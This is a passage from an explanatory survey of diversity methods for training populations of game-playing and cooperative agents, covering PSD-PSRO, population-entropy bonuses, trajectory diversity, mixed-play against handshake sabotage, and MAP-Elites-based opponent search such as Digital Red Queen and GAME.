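The two sides of the inequality are sometimes equal. The half-and-half policy from the earlier example plays ordinary rock half the time, which no mixture of S, R′ and P′ does, so adding it enlarges the hull. As before, the first player's guarantee stays at 1/5.

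The result also applies to every possible addition. Even a random policy, or one that always loses, cannot raise population exploitability, because adding a policy never removes a mixture. The only drawback of a useless policy is the computation spent training it. A diversity bonus therefore needs to reward additions that lower exploitability, not just those that enlarge the hull.

### Describing a policy without its opponents

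To reward growth of the hull, Yao and colleagues needed a distance between a new policy and the existing hull. They first describe each policy by a list of numbers called its *sequence form*. For each state and action, the list gives the product of the player's own action probabilities on the way there, including that action:

$$x(s,a)=\prod_{(\tilde s,\tilde a)\in\tau(s,a)}\pi(\tilde a\mid\tilde s)$$

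where $\tau(s,a)$ is the sequence of the player's own decisions that leads to *s* and ends with *a*. The formula assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done, so that only one such sequence leads to each state.

In sequence form, a card player who bets half the time and calls a fifth of the raises that follow has a value of 0.5 for betting and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for betting and then calling. The opponent's chance of raising does not affect these values. If two players both bet, but one calls raises and the other folds to them, their sequence forms therefore differ even if no current opponent raises. Two different policies share a sequence form only when they differ solely in states that their own earlier actions rule out, and no opponent can exploit such a difference.

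The sequence form also handles mixtures correctly. Suppose one policy always bets and calls every raise, and another never bets and would fold if it faced a raise. A player who picks one of them at random before each game will call every raise, because the player faces a raise only after betting, and only the first policy bets. Averaging the two policies' calling probabilities would wrongly give 0.5. Averaging their sequence forms gives 0.5 for betting and 0.5 for betting and then calling, and dividing the second by the first gives the correct probability, 1. The mixtures of the population's sequence forms therefore correspond exactly to its policy hull.

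### From Bregman divergence to an average over games

The distance between two sequence forms is a *Bregman divergence*. Given a strictly convex function *d*, it is

$$\mathcal{B}_d(x\,\|\,x')=d(x)-d(x')-\langle\nabla d(x'),\,x-x'\rangle$$

This is the gap between the function at *x* and the value there of its tangent at *x′*. With a single number and $d(x)=x^2$, for example, the gap is $(x-x')^2$. Yao and colleagues use a function built from the negative entropy at each state, and the divergence then splits into one term per state:

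$$\mathrm{dist}(\pi,\pi')=\sum_s x_\pi(s)\,\beta_s\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi'(s)\big)$$

The *KL divergence*, $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi'(a\mid s)}$, measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are at a state, and is zero when those probabilities are identical. The factor $x_\pi(s)$ is the product of the new policy's probabilities for its own actions on the way to the state, and $\beta_s$ is a positive weight that the designer can choose.

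Earlier work usually made this weight smaller for states later in the game. Yao and colleagues instead set it to the product of the probabilities with which some opponent policy *b* takes the actions that lead to the state. Multiplying the two players' contributions gives how often the state occurs when π plays *b*, once the sampled games account for chance events such as the deal. The sum becomes an average that a learner can estimate by playing:

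$$\mathrm{dist}(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\,b}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi'(s))\big]$$

Their method, policy space diversity PSRO or PSD-PSRO, replaces the ordinary best response with

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{u(\pi,\sigma_{-i})+\lambda\min_{\mu\in\mathcal{H}(\Pi_i)}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\,b}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(s)\,\|\,\mu(s))\big]\Big\}$$

The first term is the score against the opponents' meta-strategy. The second is the distance to the closest mixture in the hull, so a second copy of rock gets no bonus, whether or not the current equilibrium uses rock. During training, the bonus pushes the policy towards states where it already differs from that mixture and makes its actions in those states differ more.

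Finding the closest mixture exactly would mean solving another optimisation problem, so Yao and colleagues sample some mixtures and use the nearest, which can overstate the distance. If the population holds rock and paper, and the sampled mixtures play rock 90% and 20% of the time, an equal mixture of rock and paper appears to be 0.22 away, although it is already in the hull. In Leduc poker, a simplified poker with six cards, calculating the bonus took 7.9% of the computing time.

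The bonus does not use the table of results, which can greatly reduce the number of games needed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Simulation-Free PSRO* with four players, ten policies each, and 1,000 games for each combination of policies. Filling in the entries for the newest policies takes about 3.4 million games, while training a policy usually takes around 10,000.

### What the convergence theorem leaves open

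Yao and colleagues prove that, if each new policy exactly maximises the objective, the hull keeps growing until population exploitability reaches zero, at which point the hull contains an equilibrium. While exploitability is above zero, at least one player has a best response that scores more than any policy in that player's hull. Distance from the hull is zero for policies inside it and never negative, so this best response also scores more than all of them on the combined objective. The policy that maximises the objective must therefore lie outside the hull, and adding it makes the hull larger.

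This guarantee rules out the failure of rectified PSRO, which can stop early. But ordinary PSRO, the case λ = 0, has the same guarantee. The theorem therefore shows that the bonus does not prevent convergence, but gives no reason to expect faster convergence. It holds for any positive λ and gives no upper bound on how many policies the population will need.

The theorem also states that each enlargement of the hull reduces population exploitability. This does not follow, because the inequality allows exploitability to stay the same. Later work has nevertheless repeated the claim, including the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues and *Simulation-Free PSRO*.

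The earlier game with R′, P′ and S′ shows how the objective can lead to a bad choice. The first player again has S, R′ and P′, and the second player's meta-strategy is an equal mixture of rock and paper. The KL divergence is infinite when a new policy uses an action that the old ones never use, so this example gives each unused action a probability of 0.01 under the old policies. The table shows four candidates with λ = 0.5.

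| Candidate | Score | Distance from hull | Objective | First player's guarantee after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P′ (already present) | 1 | about 0 | 1.0 | 1/5 |
| Ordinary paper | 1/2 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1/5 |
| S′ | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1/3 |
| Half R, half R′ | −1/4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1/5 |

The measure corrects the mistake of response diversity: it no longer treats S′ as a copy and ranks it well above the half-and-half policy. But for any λ above about 0.11, the objective selects ordinary paper, which does no better than P′ against any opponent. PSD-PSRO could still add S′ later, so in this example the choice wastes a round of training.

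The distances in the table also depend on the assumed probability of 0.01. At 0.0001, the distances for S′ and ordinary paper would both double to 9.2, although neither policy would be more useful. The bonus can therefore depend heavily on the very small probabilities a neural network assigns to actions it almost never takes.

### Novelty counts only where opponents allow it

The derivation requires a positive weight at every state, so the opponent *b* must give every available action some probability. In their experiments, Yao and colleagues set *b* to the current meta-strategy, because they can then compute both the score and the bonus from the same games. They mention a uniformly random opponent as an alternative.

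This choice brings back the dependence on opponents that the sequence form had removed. Suppose an existing card player always bets, folds to 99% of raises and calls the other 1%. A new player also bets every time but calls every raise. The KL divergence after a raise is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, which is a large difference. If the current opponents raise in 1 game in 100, this difference adds only 0.046 to the distance, about as much as changing an even choice between two actions to 65–35 in a state that occurs in every game. If the opponents never raise, it adds nothing.

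The difference between these two players is decisive against an attacker who raises every bet, because the first player gives up the pot 99% of the time. The bonus gives that difference proper weight only once the meta-strategy raises often. By then the ordinary score also depends on how the player responds to raises, so a best response would learn to call whenever calling is profitable, even without the bonus.

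A neural network that gives every action at least a tiny probability would meet the formal condition, but the weight on the state would be tiny too. A uniformly random *b* would help with states one or two unusual moves away, but would do little for states deeper in the game. With ten actions available at each move, a state that needs five particular moves from the opponent occurs at most once in 100,000 games, and a KL divergence of 4.6 there adds less than 0.00005.

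The weighting hinders new attacks less than new defences. A policy that raises every bet creates its own unusual situations, and the bonus counts them whenever the current opponents bet. A blocker that drops to the ground would receive the bonus from its first unusual movement. But a runner that responds better to a fallen blocker would receive no bonus for it until the meta-strategy included blockers that fall. Even for attacks, the bonus depends on how different the actions are, not on how much harm they do, so a harmless fallen blocker could receive as large a bonus as a dangerous one.

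### Results in StarCraft, poker and Goofspiel

Yao and colleagues tested PSD-PSRO on the table of 888 AlphaStar policies, where it reached lower exploitability and population exploitability than the other methods, including expected cardinality and the combined bonuses of Liu, Jia and colleagues. The result supports measuring distance from the hull, but it cannot test the weighting because this game has only one state.

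Leduc poker does have states that depend on the opponent's actions. PSD-PSRO again had the lowest exploitability and population exploitability, this time compared with ordinary, rectified and Pipeline PSRO. The comparison left out the two other diversity methods from the AlphaStar test, because expected cardinality did not scale to reinforcement learning and Liu, Jia and colleagues had not released their code for complex games. The experiment therefore shows an advantage over PSRO without a diversity bonus, but it does not test PSD-PSRO against the strongest bonuses computed from the payoff table.

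*Fusion-PSRO* (2024) provides some further support. It tests a method that combines earlier policies to give each new one a better starting point. In Leduc poker, the method reached lower exploitability with the PSD bonus than without it.

Goofspiel is a bidding game. Both players hold the same set of cards and reveal a bid for each prize card at the same time, and the higher bid wins the prize. In a version with five cards, where exact exploitability is feasible to calculate, PSD-PSRO reduced it more effectively than the same three rivals. With eight cards, Yao and colleagues could only play the finished agents against each other:

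| Opponent of PSD-PSRO | PSD-PSRO's win rate |
|---|---|
| PSRO | 0.578 |
| Rectified PSRO | 0.642 |
| Pipeline PSRO | 0.630 |

Goofspiel shows why win rates are weak evidence about exploitability. In the full 13-card game, a natural policy is to bid the card that matches the prize. An opponent can beat it by 78 points to 13 by bidding one rank higher each time, except on the king, where the opponent plays the lowest card. A few matches against other kinds of opponent might not reveal this weakness. When Zhang and colleagues retested PSD-PSRO on the 13-card game in 2026, its diversity bonus lowered estimated population exploitability at equal computation with some meta-strategies but not with others.

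The weight on the bonus mattered a lot. The next table shows exploitability in Leduc poker after training with different weights, averaged over three runs.

| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.664 |

Every weight from 0.1 to 2 reduced exploitability, the best by 40%. The main poker experiment used 0.1, so its result did not depend on picking the best value in this table.

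In the game with seven humps, exploitability (multiplied by 100) fell from 40.88 with no diversity bonus to 1.72 at a bonus weight of 2, then rose to 8.22 at a weight of 50. The first drop may not be due entirely to diversity, because Pipeline PSRO had reached 2.34 without a bonus when Liu, Yu and colleagues tested it on a game with seven humps.

With a bonus weight of 5, exploitability in Leduc poker was higher than with no bonus. This is compatible with the theorem, which assumes exact optimisation and places no limit on the number of policies. A real learner has a fixed number of games for each policy, 20,000 in the main poker experiment, and a heavy bonus can lead it to use those games to learn different behaviour instead of learning to win. Yao and colleagues offer no rule for choosing the weight and leave the question to future work.

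## What does an entropy bonus over a whole population reward?

PSD-PSRO adds policies one at a time and rewards each for its distance from those already kept. Another approach trains several policies together and rewards the group for being hard to predict. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song et al., 2021) introduces such a method, MEP, for cooperative games in which an agent must work with people it has never met. An unfamiliar partner, like an unfamiliar opponent, may lead the agent into situations it never practised.

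### The entropy of an average policy

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a choice is. For a policy π in state *s* it is

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

Entropy is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action, ln 2 (0.693) for a fair coin flip, and ln 6 (1.792) for the roll of a fair die.

Zhao and colleagues average the action probabilities of all *n* policies in the population to get a *mean policy*:

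$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

The entropy of this mean policy is the *population entropy*. During training, a randomly chosen policy plays with a copy of itself and receives an extra reward of $-\alpha\ln\bar\pi(a\mid s)$ at every step, where α is the weight on the bonus. An action that the population takes half the time on average adds 0.69α, and one it takes 5% of the time adds 3.0α. The bonus applies only in states that a policy reaches when playing with its own copy.

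Population entropy has two parts:

$$H(\bar\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(\pi_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\bar\pi)$$

The entropies on the right measure the policies' own randomness, and the KL divergences measure how much each policy differs from the average. Their sum divided by *n* is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. The bonus rewards randomness and difference from the average equally, as two small populations show.

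| Population | Population entropy | Own randomness | Difference between policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always goes left, one always goes right | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both flip a coin | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The mean policy of each population goes left half the time, so both populations get the same bonus, even though the second contains the same policy twice. The bonus also doesn't make the two coin-flipping policies differ, because left and right give the same reward.

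Zhao and colleagues started from a measure that does distinguish these populations, the policies' average entropy plus the average KL divergence over all pairs. But that sum is infinite for two policies that never choose the same action, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the population size. They proved that population entropy never exceeds the sum, and used population entropy as a substitute that is more stable and takes less compute. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) instead uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence alone as its bonus, which is zero for two coin-flipping policies.

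Training with a partner that acts at random sometimes helps an agent cooperate with strangers. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis et al., 2025) describes a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb depending on the animal, and Bob must name the animal from the bulb. Ten pairs, each trained together, learned only their own preferred buttons and failed with strangers. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

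In that game, every unusual state is one move away. If a state is ten moves to the left, a policy that always goes left gets there every time, and a coin-flipper gets there once in 1,024 games. The two populations still earn the same entropy bonus at each step.

### One agent for many partners

MEP's second stage freezes the population and trains one new agent to work with all of it. Zhao and colleagues keep an early, a middle and the best version of each of five policies, which makes 15 partners. They rank the partners from 1, the one the agent currently scores best with, to 15, the one it scores worst with, and draw each in proportion to the cube of its rank. They adapted this sampling method from AlphaStar's training against opponents. The hardest partner appears in about 23% of games, and the easiest in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

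In the tests, the MEP agent played Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it for 20 points. Its partner was a model trained to imitate recorded human players, and each game lasted 400 steps. Averaged over five training runs, MEP scored higher than the other methods in all five kitchen layouts. The other methods included self-play, trajectory diversity, a version of MEP that rewarded the original sum, and fictitious co-play, which gets its variety from different random starts and old versions of each policy. Fictitious co-play used ten policies, while MEP used five.

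Zhao and colleagues then recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and had each person play with only one kind of agent. MEP again had the highest average score across the layouts, about level with pairs of humans. However, the scores for self-play and one other baseline came from an earlier study with different participants.

Removing either the entropy bonus or the preference for hard partners lowered the scores with the imitation model. But it is less clear that the bonus helped by making the population more varied. The table shows population entropy at several bonus weights.

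| Layout | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.04 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.971 | 1.057 | 1.194 | 1.127 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1.120 | 1.139 | 1.353 | 1.364 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.878 | 0.840 | 1.122 | 0.996 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.970 | 1.079 | 1.460 | 1.703 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.988 | 1.151 | 1.791 | 1.791 |

The experiments used a weight of 0.04 in Forced Coordination and 0.01 elsewhere. At 0.01, entropy hardly changed in Asymmetric Advantages and was slightly lower than without a bonus in Coordination Ring. At the highest weights in Counter Circuit, entropy reached 1.791, almost exactly the maximum for the game's six actions. A population of five policies that never randomise can have an entropy of at most ln 5, or 1.609, so part of the 1.791 must come from randomness within individual policies.

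Zhao and colleagues also give a lower bound on the agent's score with a person. If the person's probability for every action in every state is within a fraction ε of some population member's, the agent scores more than $(1-\epsilon)^T$ times its worst score with the population, where *T* is the number of steps. With ε at 1% and 400 steps, the bound is less than 2% of that worst score, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

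### Varied partners or varied starting states

Gessler and colleagues question what success in Overcooked means. They trained ten agents separately by self-play, but started training games from states saved while the ten agents played one another. Each agent still learned only with a copy of itself as its partner. The table compares the agents' scores when paired with their own copies and with the other agents.

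| Layout | Ordinary starts: own copy | Ordinary starts: strangers | Saved starts: own copy | Saved starts: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two layouts, the agents had no difficulty with unfamiliar partners even without the saved states. In the other three, the saved states closed much of the gap, though 71 points remained in Coordination Ring. Most of the failures therefore came from poor state coverage, and the agents could overcome them without practising with varied partners. MEP's advantage in the same five layouts may come largely from the states its partners happened to create.

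Coverage is not enough when partners must agree on signals. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. In one of them, self-play agents scored 154 with their own copies and −55 with unfamiliar partners. Training from saved starting states raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −17, while fictitious co-play raised it to 46. In another kitchen, saved states did better, scoring 112 compared with 1 for fictitious co-play.

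### Comparing whole games

Two policies may differ in one unimportant move or in their whole plan. *Trajectory diversity*, which Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, lets the designer set how much of a game to compare at once. A *trajectory* τ is the sequence of states and actions in one game. For each step *t*, Lupu and colleagues multiply the probabilities that policy *i* gives to the actions in the game, with less weight on actions far from *t*:

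$$\delta_{i,t}(\tau)=\prod_{t'}\pi_i(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})^{\gamma^{|t-t'|}}$$

The bonus compares this with its average over the population, $\bar\delta_t$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}_\gamma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\pi_i)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\ln\frac{\delta_{i,t}(\tau)}{\bar\delta_t(\tau)}$$

With γ = 0, only the action at step *t* counts, while γ = 1 gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between whole trajectories. Two deterministic policies that differ in just one move of a 100-step game never produce the same trajectory, so they score the maximum of 0.693 at γ = 1, but only about 0.007 at γ = 0.

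For γ = 1, *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) writes the measure, up to a scaling factor, as the entropy of the population's trajectories minus the entropy of each policy's own trajectories. Two identical policies that choose actions by coin flip therefore score 0. But the measure uses only games that the policies themselves produce, so a difference that would appear only in response to an outside player's moves does not raise the score.

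Lupu and colleagues train the population together with a common best response, which must score well with every member. They tested this in a game where one player picks a row of a ten-by-ten table and the other picks a column. The first two rows both score 1 with the first column, and each of the other eight rows scores 1 only with its own column. Two different policies can both get the full score with the same partner only if they play the first two rows and the partner plays the first column. With the bonus, 50 separately trained best responses all found this solution and got the full score with one another. Best responses trained without the bonus did only slightly better than chance.

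The improvement was smaller in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Lupu and colleagues report that separately trained agents averaged 24.09 points out of 25 when playing together, up from 23.66 for a common best response trained without the bonus. Scores within a team hardly changed.

*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) still uses the method. It trains a separate trajectory-diverse population for each of several modified rewards, then chooses each action by a vote among the resulting best responses. In another Hanabi experiment, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) varies the weight on a related bonus. With no bonus, the partners soon chose the same action almost everywhere. A weight of 1 kept them different. Raising it to 10 did not make them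 more different, and it lowered their scores when paired with copies of themselves.

### Volume on a sample of states

*Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) represents each policy by a list of its actions on a sample of states. Its method, Diversity via Determinants, computes a similarity between every pair of lists, which is 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bonus is the determinant of the matrix of similarities. Like expected cardinality, it uses the volume that a set of vectors spans, but it compares policies by their actions instead of their scores.

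Rewarding volume discourages duplicates, but rewarding average distance does not. Suppose four policies each choose a steering angle between −1 and 1. If two choose −1 and two choose 1, the average distance between pairs is 1.33. If they spread out evenly, it falls to 1.11. The determinant, which measures volume, is 0 for the first arrangement because it contains exact copies, and positive for the even spread.

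Parker-Holder and colleagues also adjust the weight on the bonus during training. An algorithm switches between weights of 0 and 0.5, favouring whichever has more often led to a higher reward. This is one way to choose a weight, but against changing opponents a higher reward may only mean that the opponents got weaker.

The method works well as an aid to exploration. In one task, a point had to get around a wall to reach its goal, and the method succeeded in all ten runs while two competing methods got stuck. In a simulated humanoid running task, the median best score was 6,091 with the bonus, compared with 5,654 for five agents without it.

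None of these tasks has an opponent or a partner, and in a game with either, a small sample of states would be a serious limitation. The experiments that introduced the method used 20 states drawn from recent training. A state that accounts for one in a thousand visits has about a 2% chance of appearing in such a sample, and a state that training never reaches cannot appear in it.

### Policies that differ by refusing to cooperate

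Fu and colleagues' objection about differences that do not matter also applies to cooperative games. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of two Overcooked teams that divide the work identically but take different routes, so members could swap teams without losing points. Sarkar and colleagues therefore count a policy as new if it scores well with its own copy and badly with the policies already found.

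This invites sabotage, because a policy can learn a *handshake*, such as putting a plate in an odd place at the start. Its copy picks up the plate but a stranger doesn't, so the policy stops cooperating with the stranger. The resulting low score makes the policy look like a new strategy, even though the two may otherwise cook in the same way. In Hanabi, policies trained like this deliberately played useless cards to end the game early.

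ADVERSITY, an earlier remedy for Hanabi, reinterprets what a player has seen as if it came from a game with its own copy, so the player cannot recognise a stranger. This requires hidden cards. For games where everything is visible, Sarkar and colleagues proposed *mixed-play*. Some training games begin with moves drawn at random from games with copies and games with strangers, then switch without warning to play with a copy, where cooperation is rewarded. A policy that sabotages the game after a failed handshake therefore loses points.

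One test of mixed-play used a game in which two players try to land on the same spot on a line, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16% of games with unfamiliar partners. With a moderate weight on mixed-play, no player stepped off, and the policy scored perfectly with a copy of itself. At twice that weight, it repeated the first policy's play in 24% of games.

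Sarkar and colleagues then had 25 people play Overcooked's Coordination Ring. The agent trained on partners from the full method had an average score of 3.68. The average was 2.48 without mixed-play, 2.24 with a bonus for different actions, and 2.08 with self-play. People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25.

Mixed-play does not always prevent sabotage. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, and policies in the Cramped Room layout scored 220 with their own copies but 2 with each other. The policies blocked the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish a dish. Gessler and colleagues had found that separately trained agents work together almost perfectly in that layout, so there was hardly any real incompatibility to discover.

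Lauffer and colleagues require every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner, which rules out blocking the plates for its own sake. To enforce this, they train each policy only to score well with a special partner, and train that partner to steer the policy's learning towards the diversity goal. In Cramped Room, the resulting policies scored 240 with copies of themselves and with each other. The method can still find real weaknesses. One self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner that moved round the kitchen in the opposite direction.

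### From partners to opponents

In a competitive game, the aim is to make the opponent fail, so a blocker that lies down and wins is playing well. Lauffer and colleagues note that their requirement changes nothing for an attacker in a zero-sum game, because minimising the victim's score is already a best response to that victim. The requirement could still matter for diversity bonuses. It would exclude a policy that earns the bonus by losing to everyone, but not the useless half-and-half policy from Yao and colleagues' example, which is a best response to an opponent who always plays scissors.

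The formulas for population entropy and trajectory diversity do not assume that players share a reward, so a designer could apply them unchanged to opponents. Population entropy would then reward opponents that act at random, like the random opponent that hardly ever won in two of Gleave and colleagues' contests.

The experiments on MEP, trajectory diversity and mixed-play all used partners rather than opponents. A human partner wants the team to succeed and reaches unfamiliar states by accident, so a good average score with 25 people is weak evidence of how an agent would do against an opponent that searches for the worst state it can reach. Gessler and colleagues' saved starting states could also help against opponents, but they came from games among ten agents trained in the same way. An attacker trained to beat one of those agents may lead it to states that none of the ten produced.

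## How do MAP-Elites and related algorithms build a population of opponents?

Quality-diversity algorithms compare a new opponent's score only with the scores of similar opponents, so a weak opponent can survive if it is unusual. Almost every diversity bonus needs a weight, and setting it too high produces opponents that are different but weak. Quality-diversity algorithms avoid this weight, but the designer has to decide which opponents count as similar.

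### Novelty search ignores the score

The idea grew out of work on searches that get stuck. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe a simulated robot in a maze, scored by how close it ends up to the goal. A robot that stops in a dead end near the goal gets a good score, and every small change to its behaviour may make that score worse. To reach the goal, it must first move away from it. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive, and the poor behaviours that lead to good ones *stepping stones*.

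Their algorithm, *novelty search*, drops the score altogether and breeds from the robots whose behaviour is most unlike anything found before. The novelty of a robot $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

The neighbours $\mu_i$ come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. Suppose a robot's behaviour is the place where it stops, and $k$ is 2. A robot that stops 1 metre from one neighbour and 3 metres from the other has a novelty of 2. Once many robots have stopped in the dead ends, only robots that stop elsewhere have high novelty.

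In the maze, novelty search reached the goal in significantly fewer attempts than a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. Novelty search also evolved two-legged robots that walked significantly farther than robots selected for distance walked.

At first, though, novelty search rewards a walking robot for falling over in a new way. A training population built this way would contain many opponents that lose to everyone. Gleave and colleagues' blocker did win games by falling over, but only in certain poses, and novelty search does not favour those poses over harmless ones. Lehman and Stanley's next algorithm therefore reintroduced the score, but compared each solution's score only with those of its 15 nearest neighbours.

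### MAP-Elites on a grid of six cells

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replaced the nearest neighbours with a fixed grid of descriptor cells. Each cell holds at most one solution, its *elite*. MAP-Elites starts with some random solutions and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored solution at random.
2. Copy it and alter the copy slightly.
3. Run the copy to measure its score and its descriptors, which determine its cell.
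4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or holds a solution with a lower score, and otherwise discard it.

Suppose the solutions are blockers in You Shall Not Pass and the runner's policy is frozen. The score is the share of games that the blocker wins. The descriptors are the blocker's average speed (slow or fast) and its average distance from the finish line (near, middle or far), so the archive has six cells. The archive starts with a slow blocker near the line that wins 30% of games and a fast one far from the line that wins 10%.

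| Parent | Cell of the altered copy | Copy's win rate | Already in that cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, near (30%) | Slow, near | 40% | 30% | Replaces it |
| Fast, far (10%) | Slow, far | 5% | Nothing | Stored |
| Slow, far (5%) | Slow, middle | 45% | Nothing | Stored |
| Slow, middle (45%) | Slow, near | 35% | 40% | Discarded |
| Slow, middle (45%) | Slow, near | 60% | 40% | Replaces it |

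In this example, with invented numbers, the blocker that wins 60% of the time descends from one that wins 5%, which a search for the single best blocker would have discarded. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites in a real run and found that their lineages passed through many different parts of the grid.

Four of the six cells now hold a solution, so archive coverage is 67%. Mouret and Clune leave out cells that no solution can fill, because some combinations of features may be impossible. The *QD-score*, which Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, used to compare algorithms, adds up the scores of the elites $x_c$ in all filled cells:

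$$\mathrm{QD}=\sum_{c\ \text{filled}} f(x_c)$$

In the example, this is 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 1.20. Six blockers that each win 20% of games would also score 1.20, with full coverage, although none of them would beat the runner often.

In preliminary experiments, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns, using connection cost and modularity as descriptors. MAP-Elites had higher coverage than ordinary evolution, random sampling and novelty search with local competition. It also found better single networks than ordinary evolution, so variety can help even when the goal is one strong solution.

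Pugh and colleagues show how much the choice of descriptor matters, again with a robot in a maze. If the descriptor is where the robot stops, a search that keeps finding new places will eventually find the goal. Another descriptor records which compass direction the robot mostly faced in each fifth of its run, which gives $4^5$ = 1,024 combinations. A search could produce all of these without any robot reaching the goal. Searching with both descriptors at once partly solved this problem. But this requires knowing a descriptor that leads to the goal, and someone looking for an agent's weaknesses usually doesn't know which features of play lead to them.

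### When the other side improves

In the example above, the runner never changed. Suppose it now trains until it beats the slow blocker near the line in 90% of games. The archive still lists that blocker's win rate as 60%. A new blocker in the same cell that wins 30% of games against the improved runner would be a better opponent, but MAP-Elites would discard it because 30% is below the recorded 60%.

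Descriptors can go out of date too, as opponents change. A blocker that waits for the runner and then charges is slow against a runner that trips at the start and fast against one that gets close, so its cell depends on its opponent.

Earlier work mostly avoided the problem by freezing one side permanently, as researchers also do when they use MAP-Elites to test a finished agent. For training, a designer can instead freeze the opponents temporarily, fill an archive against them, and then start a new archive against new opponents.

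### Digital Red Queen keeps one winner per round

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) does this with Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a memory of 8,000 cells and try to make each other crash. The programs take turns executing instructions, and any program can overwrite any cell, including its rivals' code. At each time step, the programs still running share a fixed reward, so a program gains both by surviving and by eliminating others. In a duel worth 2 points in total, a program whose rival crashes halfway through gets 1.5 points and the rival gets 0.5.

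Digital Red Queen starts with one program. In each round, it evolves new programs to do well in a battle against the winners of all earlier rounds, then adds the best one to the opponents for later rounds. This resembles PSRO with equal weights on the population, except that all the opponents fight in the same battle.

MAP-Elites runs the search within each round. Its two descriptors are the number of threads (parallel lines of execution) a program launches and how much of the memory it uses. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, alters the programs, because random edits to this kind of code usually break it.

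A single round of evolution produces specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs beat 89.1% of the human-written ones, but on average each beat or tied with only 27.9% of them.

They then made 96 longer runs, each starting from a different human-written program, and tested the winners against 317 human-written programs not seen in training. The share of these programs that a winner beat or tied with rose over the rounds. One winner, shown as an example of strong play, beat 80% of the 317 and tied with another 4%. The other 49 beat it, though none of them had been written with this opponent in mind.

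The share rose even when each round used only the latest winner as an opponent. But training against only the latest winner often led to rock-paper-scissors cycles among the winners. Training against winners from up to ten rounds produced 77% fewer cycles.

To test the archive's contribution, Kumar and colleagues put all programs into a single cell, so that only the best one survived. The search then found weaker programs, especially in later rounds. They scored the programs against the earlier winners, so the result shows that an archive helps to find a strong reply to known opponents, but not that it makes programs better against unseen ones.

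Every round fills an archive, but only the winner becomes an opponent in later rounds. The archive's variety helps the search, but the resulting population of opponents may not be varied. Winners from separate runs slowly became more alike in their results against the 317 human-written programs, while their code stayed as different as before. This trend was weak and visible only across many runs.

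### GAME passes on many opponents

Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, keep a whole set of opponents from each round. Their algorithm, GAME, takes turns evolving the two sides of a contest, called Red and Blue:

1. Freeze a set of Blue solutions, which are random at the start. Each is a *task* for Red.
2. Create a separate archive of Red solutions for each task.
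3. Pick a task at random, make a new Red solution by altering or combining stored ones from any archive, and play it against the task. Store it in that task's archive if it is new enough or beats the elite in its cell.
4. When the generation's games run out, pool all the Red elites and sort them by descriptor into as many groups as there are tasks. Take the highest scorer from each group.
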